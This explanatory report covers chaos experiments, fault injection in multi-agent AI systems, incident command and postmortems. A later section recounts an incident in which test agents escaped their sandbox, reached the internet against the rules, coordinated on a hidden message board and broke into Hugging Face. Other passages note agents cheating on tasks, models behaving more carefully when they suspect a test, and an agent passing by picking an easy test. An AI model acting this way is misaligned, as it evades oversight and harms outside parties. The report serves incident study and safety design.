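A Netflix service called Gallery chooses the rows of pictures on each user's home screen. If Gallery fails, the program that calls it should use a fallback, such as an older selection or one that isn't personalized. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes how a fictional engineer named Alice would check that the fallback works.

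1. **Define the steady state.** Alice needs a measure of normal service as users experience it. Netflix uses the number of videos that users start each second, which follows a regular daily pattern. Processor load would be a poor choice because it can rise without affecting anyone.
2. **State the expectation.** Users will start about as many videos when Gallery is down as when it is working.
3. **Inject the fault within a limited blast radius.** For 30 minutes, the platform diverts 0.15% of requests to a new group of servers on which every call to Gallery fails immediately.
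4. **Compare with a control.** Another 0.15% of requests go to a second new group, which runs the same software without the fault. Alice compares video starts in the two groups and checks that the fallbacks worked.
5. **Stop on harm.** Engineers can end the experiment early if more detailed measurements, such as response times, show trouble. In the later version described in *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), the platform itself watches for harm to customers, removes the extra servers afterwards and runs a statistical comparison of the groups.

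The control group is necessary because traffic changes all the time. If video starts fell by 2% during the half hour, Alice couldn't tell from the experimental group alone whether the cause was Gallery or a football match on another channel. Because the blast radius is limited, even if every request in the experimental group failed, the damage would equal only 2.7 seconds of complete outage, or about a thousandth of the monthly error budget at a 99.9% objective.

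Fallbacks need this kind of testing because they can make a failure worse. Suppose service A gets its data from B, which gets it from C. When C becomes overloaded, B starts returning errors, and A falls back to querying C directly. The extra requests push C into a full outage. Each service has behaved roughly as designed, so a test of A alone would probably pass.

Netflix's platform could inject only two kinds of fault, an error message and a delay. These covered a lot because most problems inside a conventional service reach the programs that call it as one or the other. They cover much less in a system of AI agents, because an agent can reply on time and in the correct format but give a wrong answer.

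### Evidence from services run by people

Google and Netflix both report good results. Krishnan writes that Google fixes 80% to 85% of the issues each exercise raises, and that failures that were serious two or three years earlier had become easy to handle. Netflix's engineers came to design routinely for the loss of a machine. But these accounts come from the people who ran the programs, and neither company compared itself with a similar one that had no program. The accounts are good evidence that exercises find faults, but weak evidence about how many outages the exercises prevent.

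Both Netflix papers also cite an outside study of distributed data systems, which traced 92% of catastrophic failures to software that mishandled a non-fatal error. Error-handling code seldom runs in normal operation, so its bugs can go unnoticed, and injecting errors makes it run. This is a good reason to expect chaos experiments to find serious faults, but it doesn't measure how much the experiments help.

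The practitioner literature adds little on this point. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 online articles from 2019 to 2024, 32 of them from vendors' websites. It classifies what the articles recommend but doesn't measure outages before and after exercises. Its most useful finding is that practitioners now stress containing the impact of an experiment, which was not one of the four original principles. It also cites a survey in which a quarter of respondents put the average cost of an hour of server downtime at $301,000 to $400,000. Such figures help justify exercises to management, but they don't show how much downtime an exercise prevents.

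### Faults in the tools that agents use

Researchers first injected faults into the tools of single agents. In ReliabilityBench, Gupta made 15% to 20% of tool calls go wrong in simulated tasks such as booking travel and handling support tickets. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while a more elaborate one that reflected on its failures before retrying recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simple designs are more reliable under stress and that rate limits, where a tool temporarily refuses further requests, do the most harm.

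The samples are too small to support either conclusion firmly. Each type of fault had 80 runs, so the reported success rates of 98.75% with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits amount to 79 and 75 successes, a difference of four that could easily be due to chance. The agents also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) makes the faults more realistic by matching them to incidents recorded in 1,774 software repositories related to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Some of the injected faults are permanent and others come and go, and retrying helps only with the second kind. The paper's main conclusion, stated in its subtitle, is that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance".

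### Faults between agents

A fault in one part of a group of agents can affect the rest, and tracing it is hard because the same task can unfold differently each time. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this problem. The tool records every message, tool call and model call in a run, and can delay, drop or damage them at chosen points. Engineers run a task normally, run it again with a fault, and compare the two records step by step.

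The researchers tried the tool on ChatDev, in which several agents design, write and test a program together. They ran 30 tasks five times under each condition. Delaying one message between agents by one second lengthened the run by a mean of 59 seconds and a median of 6.6. For a one-second delay in a model call, the mean was 48 seconds and the median 13.9. A few very long runs evidently account for most of the averages, and ChatDev runs vary in length even without added delays. Comparing two sets of normal runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

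The largest study, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including web administration, software repair and office work, with three inexpensive models. The researchers damaged messages at three points: when one agent asked another to do something, a tool or website returned a result, or an agent handed its evidence to the agent that would check it or decide. Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task.

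Some of these failures were silent, meaning the group carried on with no immediate sign of trouble and failed later. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault in the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content is missing, but the message is still readable | 76.2% |
| The content is altered | 26.3% |
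| An old message arrives in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| A request never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives, or arrives after the deadline | 0% |

A simple timer can detect a missing message because the agent is left waiting, but an agent that receives an incomplete message can continue working. In one run, an agent collected evidence from a discussion site and passed it to a verifier, but the injected fault removed three required fields. The verifier accepted the message anyway. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence no longer supported it. The overall failure rate would be lower if only the answer mattered, but this stricter standard is sensible for a payment or a medical record, where somebody may later have to show why a decision was right.

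A fault did less harm when agents had another chance to get the information. In one comparison on web administration tasks, the researchers suppressed a tool's result in 110 runs. The agents later retrieved the table they needed in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The agents never retrieved it in the other 28 runs, all of which failed.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces *AgentChaosBench*, a benchmark for the separate skill of detecting such faults afterwards. It contains 275 runs of five agent systems, some normal and others with one of ten known faults, such as a corrupted tool result or a bypassed safety check. A diagnosis method receives the records without the labels and must identify what went wrong and where. A company could check its own monitoring the same way, by planting faults in a few runs and counting how many the monitoring agent reports.

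### Which protections helped

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the layout of the group of agents mattered far more than the choice of model. In two of the layouts, evidence reached the final decision by a single route, and only about 3% of runs with a fault succeeded. In the third, the worker also sent its evidence directly to the deciding agent, and 53% succeeded. On a matched set of runs, switching to that layout turned 19% to 27% of failures into successes, while switching to another model did so for at most 4.5%.

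This advantage was partly built into the test, because the injected faults did not normally affect the extra route. When the researchers damaged every route in a follow-up test, none of 18 runs succeeded. The result therefore supports sending information by an independent route, but is little evidence about flat organizations in general. The extra route also did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 16.6% of runs with it and 17.6% without it. Because it prevented so many of the obvious failures, silent ones made up more than half of the failures that remained.

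Zhou and colleagues then tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. The first, resending lost messages and discarding duplicates, raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated. It hardly helped with damaged evidence, because another copy of the same damaged message would have repeated the error. The second checked that all the required evidence was present and consistent, and reread the original source if it wasn't. This raised success from 55.6% to 100% when content was missing.

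The checks were useful even where every task succeeded without them. In one test of the layout with the extra route, 97.2% of the runs with a fault accepted wrong evidence at some point and still finished correctly. An error budget would have recorded no failures, and only the detailed records showed that the group was relying entirely on its backup route.

*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) tests protection against the loss of whole agents. Each agent has a companion program that all its messages pass through. If the agent doesn't answer in time, the companion has it replaced with a new agent in the same role. The companions also use a language model to check other agents' work against what the role requires. They send poor work back with comments, and replace an agent that keeps failing.

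The researchers killed each agent with a probability of 30%. In separate tests, they gave a fifth of the agents damaged instructions or damaged a fifth of the agents' outputs. They added their protection to MetaGPT and RTADev, two existing designs for teams that write software. Without faults, the unprotected teams completed 70.5% and 66.3% of the work on a set of 21 desktop programs. The table gives their results with faults.

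| Team | Killed agents | Altered prompts | Corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 7.4% | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| MetaGPT with MA-Mesh | 66.9% | 56.9% | 59.1% |
| RTADev | 21.9% | 39.6% | 33.9% |
| RTADev with MA-Mesh | 62.1% | 56.9% | 64.7% |

Replacement and checking worked much better together than separately. On a set of web programs with all three faults at once, the full system scored 49.8%. It scored 17.6% without the checks and 4.1% without replacement, and with neither it completed nothing. The protected system also cost less per task than unprotected RTADev, at 17 cents compared with 18.

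The gains are large, but many of the faults were easy to spot. Damaged prompts and messages had their words shuffled, or had 60% of them deleted or replaced with random characters. The companions identified all of the killed agents and 75% to 82% of the scrambled outputs, but only 56% to 60% of the outputs affected when a malicious agent wrote misleading text that made sense. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and the results improved when the companions used stronger models. Lee and colleagues also assume that the companions and the agent that creates replacements never fail, so those would be the next parts to test in a real organization.

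### A worked example: losing the reviewer

Suppose an online shop has four agents that write, review, deploy and monitor changes to its payment software. On its own, the writing agent gets 80% of changes right. The reviewing agent catches half of the mistakes and has them corrected, which raises the success rate to 90%. The engineers believe that if the reviewing agent stops working, a replacement will take over and the rate will stay at 90%. But the deploying agent might treat a missing review as approval, and the rate would then fall to 80%.

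To find out, the engineers prepare a copy of the payment software, a set of test cards and several hundred different change requests whose correct results they know. They randomly assign the requests to two groups. In the experimental group, they kill the reviewing agent as soon as it receives a change. A program then checks whether the software works correctly.

The number of runs follows from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

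*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs in each group. With 20 runs in each group, the engineers would expect 18 successes in one and 16 in the other, a gap that chance often produces. Smaller effects need many more runs, and detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 680 per group. The 400 runs in the example would cost $200 at 50 cents a task, and the engineers would also need to prepare requests with known answers.

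Looking directly for the failure takes fewer runs than comparing success rates. The engineers want to know whether a change can go live without a review, and a single case proves that it can. If this happens in one run in ten, 30 runs have a 96% chance of showing it at least once. It is therefore worth listing the events that should never happen and searching the records for them, as well as comparing success rates.

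Killing the reviewing agent is the easy test. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the engineers should also cut its messages short. For example, "Approved, provided that refunds are switched off first" becomes dangerous if only the first word arrives.

They would have trouble running the experiment on live work with a blast radius as small as Netflix's. If the company's agents do 1,000 tasks a day, 0.15% is 1.5 tasks a day, so each group would take more than four months to reach 200 tasks. Netflix can learn from a tiny share of its traffic because its total traffic is so large. An organization of agents usually has to expose a larger share of its work or run the experiment on a copy of the system, which may differ from the original in ways that matter.

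### Agents that run the experiments

Agents can also run chaos experiments on ordinary software. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, a system that tests services running on Kubernetes, which is software for starting and managing programs across many machines. ChaosEater's agents read a service's configuration files, define its steady state, and write small programs to check it. They then invent a scenario, such as a rush of shoppers on Black Friday, choose faults to imitate it, and have an existing tool inject them. If a check fails, an agent edits the configuration and the experiment runs again.

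The researchers tested ChaosEater with GPT-4o on two services, each with a planted weakness. One was a single web server that would never restart after a crash. The other was a demonstration shop with 29 configuration files, in which the customer-facing part ran as only one copy. ChaosEater fixed the web server in all five attempts, at 21 cents and 11 minutes each. It fixed the shop in four of five, at 84 cents and 25 minutes each. Both weaknesses are well known, so the study doesn't show whether the system would find an unfamiliar one. Finding and fixing a weakness in advance is also a different skill from repairing a service that is already failing, which other benchmarks test.

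In the fifth attempt at the shop, ChaosEater completed a valid experiment, found nothing to change and left the weakness in place. An agent that chooses both the expectation and the fault can pass by choosing an easy test, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. People, or at least a separate agent, should therefore decide what the service must withstand. Kikuta and colleagues restrict ChaosEater to development systems for security reasons. They propose limiting its blast radius and adding a separate monitor before it is used beyond those systems.

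### Drills when the staff are models

For the agents in an organization, game days and chaos experiments become much the same exercise. Google bars an expert from an exercise to test whether the rest of the staff can manage. Engineers can test the same thing by killing a reviewing agent, and they can also add a control group and repeat the test 200 times.

Drills are easier to repeat with AI agents than with people. A particular disaster can surprise a human team only once, and Google holds its company-wide event once a year. If an agent has no memory of the last drill, engineers can run the same scenario thousands of times, change one detail, and run it again. Those runs can measure precisely how the agent handles that scenario, but they show almost nothing about how it would handle others. To test a wider variety of faults, people still have to imagine them or draw on records of real incidents.

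Practice alone doesn't make agents any better. Google's staff remembered where the communications plan was, and Robbins learned from the fire service that skill comes only from regular drills. An agent that handles a drill badly will handle the next one just as badly unless someone adds to its instructions, stores a note it will read, changes the software around it or trains the model on what happened. Any of these changes may fail, so the engineers should run the drill again, preferably with a somewhat different fault. For example, a note to call a replacement if the reviewer is silent may pass the original test but do nothing about a review that arrives cut in half.

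The people in an organization of AI agents still learn from experience. A manager who reads a daily summary may never have had to stop the agents, find the right password or approve a payment by hand. A drill in which the agents become unavailable would show whether anyone can do these things, and the manager would remember it.

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. People know about drills too, and Google tells its staff when an alert is part of a drill so that they don't neglect a real emergency. This knowledge does little harm when the drill is for training, but if the drill is meant to measure how an agent will behave, an agent that is more careful in it than at work makes the organization look safer than it is.

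Staged scenarios with invented companies and a contrived disaster are probably the easiest for agents to recognize as tests. A dropped message or a slow tool during real work is much harder to spot, which is another reason to run experiments on the live system with a limited blast radius. The tool in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* marks each response it has tampered with, so that nobody mistakes it for a real one. An agent that can read the mark can tell that the fault was injected, so the mark belongs in a log that only the engineers can read.

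## Incident command roles

Drills find some weaknesses early, but services still break, and often several people try to fix them at once. Incident command settles in advance who makes decisions, who changes the system and who keeps everyone else informed. Software companies took the method from California firefighters, who developed it after agencies fighting the same fires struggled to work together.

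### From the California wildfires to Google

In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people in 13 days, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. The agencies cooperated as well as they could, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, but poor communication and coordination held them back. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System* lists the problems of the time: too many people reported to one supervisor, agencies used different terms and incompatible radios, and lines of authority were unclear. The worst problem was probably that nobody had clearly stated the responders' objectives.

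Congress funded research on a remedy in 1971, and the Forest Service developed it with state and local fire departments in a program called FIRESCOPE. The agencies agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and used parts of the system on several wildfires in 1978. By 1981 Southern California's major fire agencies used it widely, including for emergencies other than fires. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security asked emergency responders at every level of government to adopt it, according to the IBM Center for the Business of Government's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*. Google's *Incident Response* dates the system to 1968, but FIRESCOPE's record starts with the 1970 fires.

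Google's version has four main roles, which Google's *Managing Incidents* describes.

- The incident commander keeps track of the whole incident, assigns the other roles and holds any role that nobody else has taken.
- The operations lead works on the repair. Only the operations team may change the system during the incident.
- The communications lead sends regular updates to the responders and to everyone waiting for news.
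- The planning lead arranges handoffs, files bugs and records every temporary change so that someone can undo it later.

The commander also keeps a live incident document that several people can edit at once. It can be messy, but the most important information belongs at the top. When a shift ends, the outgoing commander briefs the successor by phone or video, says explicitly that the successor is now in command, and stays on the call until the successor confirms it.

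Google explains the roles with an invented outage. Mary, the on-call engineer, is too busy with the repair to think about the wider situation or tell anyone what she is doing. Vice presidents keep asking her when the outage will be over. Malcolm, whom a colleague has called without telling Mary, thinks of an improvement and installs it on the live servers, which restart and then fail. In the second version, Mary asks a colleague to take command as soon as a second data center fails. The colleague writes the updates and makes sure that anyone who joins takes tasks from Mary and reports back to her.

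One person often fills several roles at the start of an incident, which is usually fine. Great Circle's *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018) makes an exception for commander and technical lead, because the two jobs differ so much that people have trouble switching between them. This is a practitioner's judgment based on incidents at Google and elsewhere, and an outage at Google supports it.

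### One outage, hour by hour

The outage affected Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs customers' programs on groups of machines called clusters. At 6:41 a.m. Pacific time, Zara, the on-call engineer in London, received an alert that attempts to create new clusters were failing. She declared an incident at 7:06, which made her the commander by default, and opened a chat channel. By 7:24 a support engineer had posted a notice to customers.

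For the next hour, the responders checked the network, the available capacity and the process that issues security certificates to new machines. Each of these seemed to work when checked separately. Zara had the title of commander, but she was also troubleshooting, and the others followed their own leads without coordination.

Il-Seong, an experienced engineer, arrived at the Seattle office at 8:45. He ruled out the day's software release as the cause, started a shared document for notes and suggested calling in three more teams. By 9:10 a dozen people were in the channel, and after two and a half hours they had found neither a cause nor a way to stop the failures. Zara decided to hand command to Il-Seong before the usual 10 a.m. shift change because he knew the incident system better.

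Il-Seong made Zara the operations lead and gave communications to a colleague named Herais, who immediately emailed several developer lists to ask for experts. Puanani, a security engineer, joined in response and noticed that the certificate-signing program wasn't starting, apparently because its package was corrupt. Another engineer was able to download the package in the United States but not in Europe. By 9:56 the team had a plausible cause.

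The package seemed to come from Docker, an outside supplier. Il-Seong assigned one person to get Docker to repair it and another to make the clusters fetch it from somewhere else. He moved detailed debugging to the shared document, which left the channel free for decisions. The second fix required an hour-long rebuild. At 10:59, with the rebuild 90% done, the team found another place that used the bad package and had to start again.

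Meanwhile an engineer named Tugay thought of having the clusters use a copy stored at Google instead. He asked the team that ran the storage whether this was possible, began to set it up, and discovered that the clusters were already using Google's copy, which meant the corruption was inside Google. Tugay told the channel at 11:29, and Il-Seong paged the storage team at 11:37. That team deleted the corrupt copy at 11:59, and the errors had stopped by 12:11.

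Tugay's idea was as spontaneous as Malcolm's, but he checked with the owners of the system and told everyone what he had found. The communications role also clearly helped, because Herais's email reached the person who found the faulty program. The overall effect of the formal structure is less clear. The team found a plausible cause within about 45 minutes of the handover, after failing for two and a half hours, but by then it also had many more experts. Google thinks the responders could have ended the outage by 10 a.m. by returning all packages to a known good state, but they had no tool ready for this, and a commander can order a rollback only if the means to do it already exist.

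Long incidents also wear people out. Google published an account from PagerDuty, a company that makes alerting software, of a 2017 incident that lasted more than ten hours. PagerDuty replaced the commander and the on-call engineers every four hours, both to let them rest and to bring in new ideas.

### When to declare an incident

These roles exist only after someone declares an incident. Google's guidelines call for declaring one if the problem needs a second team, customers can see it, or an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it.

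In 2017, the team behind the Google Home smart speaker went nearly two weeks without declaring an incident. On May 22, a developer noticed that a new software version was fetching voice-recognition files far too often, and he stopped the release. A colleague linked the problem to a known bug. The team got the servers' traffic limit raised temporarily and resumed the release. Customers began reporting errors on May 31, and raising the limit again seemed to help. The release then reached every device on a Saturday, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. The team found the real cause only after a third increase ended the outage.

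The team was right to raise the limit before it understood the fault, because mitigation comes first. But it shouldn't have relied on that mitigation to resume the release while it still didn't know what was wrong.

Google reports that declared incidents end sooner and that incident management has shortened its average recovery time, but it gives no figures for either claim. A fair comparison would also be difficult, because the problems that teams declare as incidents tend to differ from those they handle informally.

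### How a rigid hierarchy adapts

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, of the Berkeley group, published a study in 2001 of how a fire department used incident command. They found that the department regularly made the system flexible, although its fixed roles, written procedures and chain of command make it look like the sort of bureaucracy that copes badly with surprises. *Integrated System Design*, a later paper on workplaces that can adapt, names the four mechanisms Bigley and Roberts described.

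- Structure elaborating means building the organization at the scene. The first captain to arrive takes command, sizes up the fire, makes a first plan and assigns roles to crews as they come in.
- Role switching means that people drop one role and take up another as the emergency changes.
- Authority migration means that a decision moves to whoever has the relevant expertise, while the formal ranks stay the same.
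- System resetting means abandoning an approach that has failed and reorganizing around a new one.

The Google outage illustrates most of these. Zara arrived first and took command, then switched to operations when Il-Seong took over. Il-Seong organized the work around whoever turned out to know something useful.

These mechanisms also partly resolve the conflict Perrow saw between central control and local judgment. The commander sets the objectives and decides who may act, and the people closest to the problem decide how. This arrangement works only if the commander can tell who has the relevant expertise.

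Bigley and Roberts drew their theory from a single department, so their study, like the carrier research, has no comparison group. The IBM Center's report claims "remarkable success" for incident command over three decades, "when used appropriately". That qualification makes the claim hard to test, because anyone can blame a failed response on inappropriate use afterwards.

### The Hugging Face incident

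In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to show what the models could do. Many were trying to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several chances to intervene earlier.

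The agents had access to an internal service that supplied software packages. In mid-May some of them started leaving notes for one another on it. On May 26 agents used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

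Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service and it stopped working. Responders opened a security incident on July 5, found that agents had taken over the service, and took it offline. They brought a rebuilt version online early on July 6 with the known flaw fixed, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8 (UTC), less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through it again, and later that day they had a new message board.

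Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI's responders to investigate, and on July 20 they found that credentials in their agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. They then stopped the evaluations, 55 days after the first internet access and 23 days after the alert that the on-call staff had judged harmless enough to let the run continue.

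Incident command is meant to prevent two of the failures. In the first, the responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of the board and of how much the agents' communication mattered. They would have learned about it from a live incident document opened in June and handed on. The second failure was restarting too early, the same mistake the Google Home team made. OpenAI had rebuilt the package service, but this did not change what the model had already learned. The agents that rediscovered the service on July 8 came from a model that had trained while the earlier board and internet route were available.

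Google's tests for declaring an incident would have helped little in May or June, because no customer could see a problem and the responders in June had an explanation for what they saw. The alert in July came from an ordinary outage, which might not have happened if the agents had sent less traffic.

Stopping that one run on June 27 would probably not have prevented the break-in, because the agents responsible came from later runs and used a different flaw. OpenAI would have had to suspend all such tests until it understood why the agents were working together. This reconstruction depends on OpenAI's own account of its response, which the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not examine.

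### OpenAI's revised response process

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to misbehaving models. When it published its report in August 2026, some of the changes were in place and others were still planned.

| | Google's incident command | OpenAI's revised process |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a response | A second team is needed, customers notice, or an hour's analysis fails | Severity triggers for behavior such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorized coordination between agents (planned) |
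| Who decides | One commander, at first the person who declares the incident | Named teams, with defined rights to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart (planned) |
| How people find out | Alerts, then updates from the communications lead | Monitors of the models' reasoning and actions, with a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes; the most severe alerts page someone at any hour |
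| What happens in doubt | Mitigate first, then look for the cause | Pause the activity if responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

The severity triggers address the mistake made in June, when responders accepted that the agents were communicating but misjudged how much it mattered. A rule about false alarms might not have corrected this, because they could have called the alert real but harmless. If the list of behaviors that require escalation includes unauthorized coordination, the people on call don't have to recognize its importance at the time. The plan also covers reports from employees, so it would apply to what the internal team saw in May.

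Under the rule to pause when in doubt, responders need a reason to let an experiment continue, whereas previously they needed a reason to stop it. The burden this adds depends on how often the monitors are wrong. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents and the monitors raised a severe false alarm on one in 10,000, responders would have three to clear up. At one in 1,000, they would have 30 and might start dismissing alerts to keep the research going.

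OpenAI's plan differs most from classical incident command in who is in charge. OpenAI expects "safety, security and research teams" to pause the activity, and it will assign each important decision to someone. The published changes don't mention putting one commander in charge, although the existing response plan they extend may. Dividing decisions among specialists makes sense when an incident involves both computer security and a model's behavior. But if the security team wants to isolate a system that the research team is using to study the agents, somebody has to settle the matter quickly. Firefighters gave that job to one person because unclear authority had done so much harm in 1970.

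Perhaps the most useful addition is a rule, set in advance, that a named person must approve restoration. On July 7, that person would have had to agree that it was safe to resume testing. They might still have said yes, but they would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing.

OpenAI's 30-minute goal for notification is fast by human standards but slow for agents. On July 11, agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from one of the company's servers, so a notification that met the goal could have arrived too late to prevent this. The agents then took nearly 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters, so a pause within an hour would have prevented most of the damage. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the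 break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about this case when it made the claim, and the next one may look different.

People also have to respond when they are paged. OpenAI is working on software that ends an evaluation if they don't, and on a tool to halt every run of a given type at once. The British nuclear industry has a similar safeguard in its thirty-minute rule, which calls for safety responses needed within the first thirty minutes of a fault to be automatic.

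### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

While OpenAI's staff lacked a shared picture of the incident, the agents were developing a kind of incident organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the July board. The investigation relied heavily on other AI agents to read the records. Nobody had assigned the agents on the board roles, but they began marking messages with words such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work on shared systems.

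One agent took on a role much like a commander's. It concluded that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything", and it sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. It had taken over from an earlier agent, which had the same task but less computing budget left and passed on its notes in writing.

The markers sometimes worked well. In one case a team had agreed that only one agent, the owner, could write to a shared file. The file disappeared and the owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown for anyone to veto the restoration, and restored the file when no one did. The owner later returned and thanked the agent that had restored it.

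At other times the same conventions failed. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, and nobody did. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

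These cases show that agents can invent workable rules for sharing a system when they have a common goal and a place to write. It's unclear how much the rules helped, because there was no similar group without them for comparison. The agents also had relevant training. Their training data presumably described holds and vetoes, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool.

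The episode is also poor evidence that agents would restrain one another. The markers protected the agents' project from accidents, but no agent used one to question whether the project should go ahead. One agent that had obtained outside credentials noted that they had no HOLDs on them and concluded that it was free to see what they could access. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main attack joined in, although agents recognized that it was out of bounds.

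### Which roles agents still need

The usual argument for a separate commander is that a person can't repair a system and oversee the whole response at once. This applies less clearly to agents. The chat log of the Google outage ran to 26,000 words, which a tired engineer joining five hours in can't absorb but a current model can read in seconds. A single agent could plausibly keep track of the entire incident.

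A second agent may still be useful as commander. An agent that has spent an hour on one theory has a transcript full of reasons to believe it, and a fresh copy that sees only the symptoms and the actions taken might question the theory sooner. But both copies share the model's blind spots, and every extra role adds messages that can be lost or damaged, which is the weakness Zhou and colleagues found in their experiments.

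A fair test would give one agent and a team of agents the same staged incidents, the same model and the same total computing budget. Otherwise the team might do better just because it used more computation. The test should measure any new damage the responders cause, like the damage Malcolm caused, as well as how quickly they fix the original fault.

Uncoordinated changes are still a problem with agents, which make them faster than people do. Suppose an online shop's payment software starts charging customers twice. The monitoring agent orders a rollback while the writing agent, responding to the same alert, releases a corrected version. The rollback removes the correction if it arrives last; otherwise, the shop runs untested code while the monitoring agent operates as if the old version had been restored.

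Google's rule that only the operations team may change the system would prevent this, but people follow such a rule from habit and training. With agents, software can enforce it, so they don't have to rely on a countdown, a precedent and goodwill as the agents on the message board did. A small program grants one agent at a time the right to change the payment software, for perhaps ten minutes, and numbers each grant one higher than the last. The deployment system refuses any order with a lower number than the latest grant. If the agent with grant 7 stops responding, its right expires and another agent receives grant 8. If the first agent then resumes and tries to finish its change, the system rejects its order.

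Agents don't get tired, but they still need handoffs because a run can end when its budget is spent, its transcript grows too long or its machine restarts. This may happen without warning, so an agent should update the incident document after every action rather than at the end of a shift. Agents also need a stronger check than the spoken confirmation used at Google, since a language model will readily agree that it is now in command. The new agent could state which version is running, which changes are temporary and who may make more changes, and a program could compare these answers with the actual system before giving the agent control.

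The communications role matters more in an organization of agents because the people in charge read much more slowly than the agents write. The manager of the online shop needs a message within minutes, short enough to act on, saying that customers are paying twice.

The authority to stop the work can't rest with the agents alone. A sailor who halts flights on an aircraft carrier relies on everyone else to obey, and a STOP message on the agents' board worked only to the extent that other agents chose to obey it. Someone outside the group has to be able to cut off its computing power or access without its cooperation. The attack on Hugging Face lost momentum in roughly this way, though not because anyone had decided to stop it. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside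 process killed them. OpenAI's responders didn't connect their agents with the break-in until eight days later.

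## Blameless postmortems for people and for AI agents

The people who restore a service often still don't know why it broke. In a blameless postmortem, the organization tries to find the cause and lists what it will change, and it promises not to punish anyone. That promise means little to an AI agent, which has no job or reputation to lose. Other parts of the practice may suit agents better than people, because an agent leaves a detailed record and engineers can sometimes rerun it from just before its mistake.

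### How a postmortem works

Google's 2016 book advises teams to agree on what will trigger a postmortem before an incident happens. The usual triggers are an outage that users notice, any loss of data, an emergency step such as a rollback, a slow recovery, and a monitoring failure that left a person to discover the problem. Anyone with a stake in the service can also request a postmortem.

The book's example is an invented outage at a service that searches the works of Shakespeare. After a new sonnet is discovered, huge numbers of people search for a word from it that appears in none of his other works. Each failed search leaks a little of a limited resource. Nobody had noticed the leak at normal traffic, but under the heavier load the servers run out of the resource and crash, and the service is down for 66 minutes.

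The engineers write a minute-by-minute timeline from the news report to the recovery. They then list the contributing factors, the leak and the sudden traffic, which did serious damage only together. Separate headings cover what went well, what went wrong and where the team got lucky. The luck here was that the server logs happened to point to the exhausted resource, which the team couldn't count on next time.

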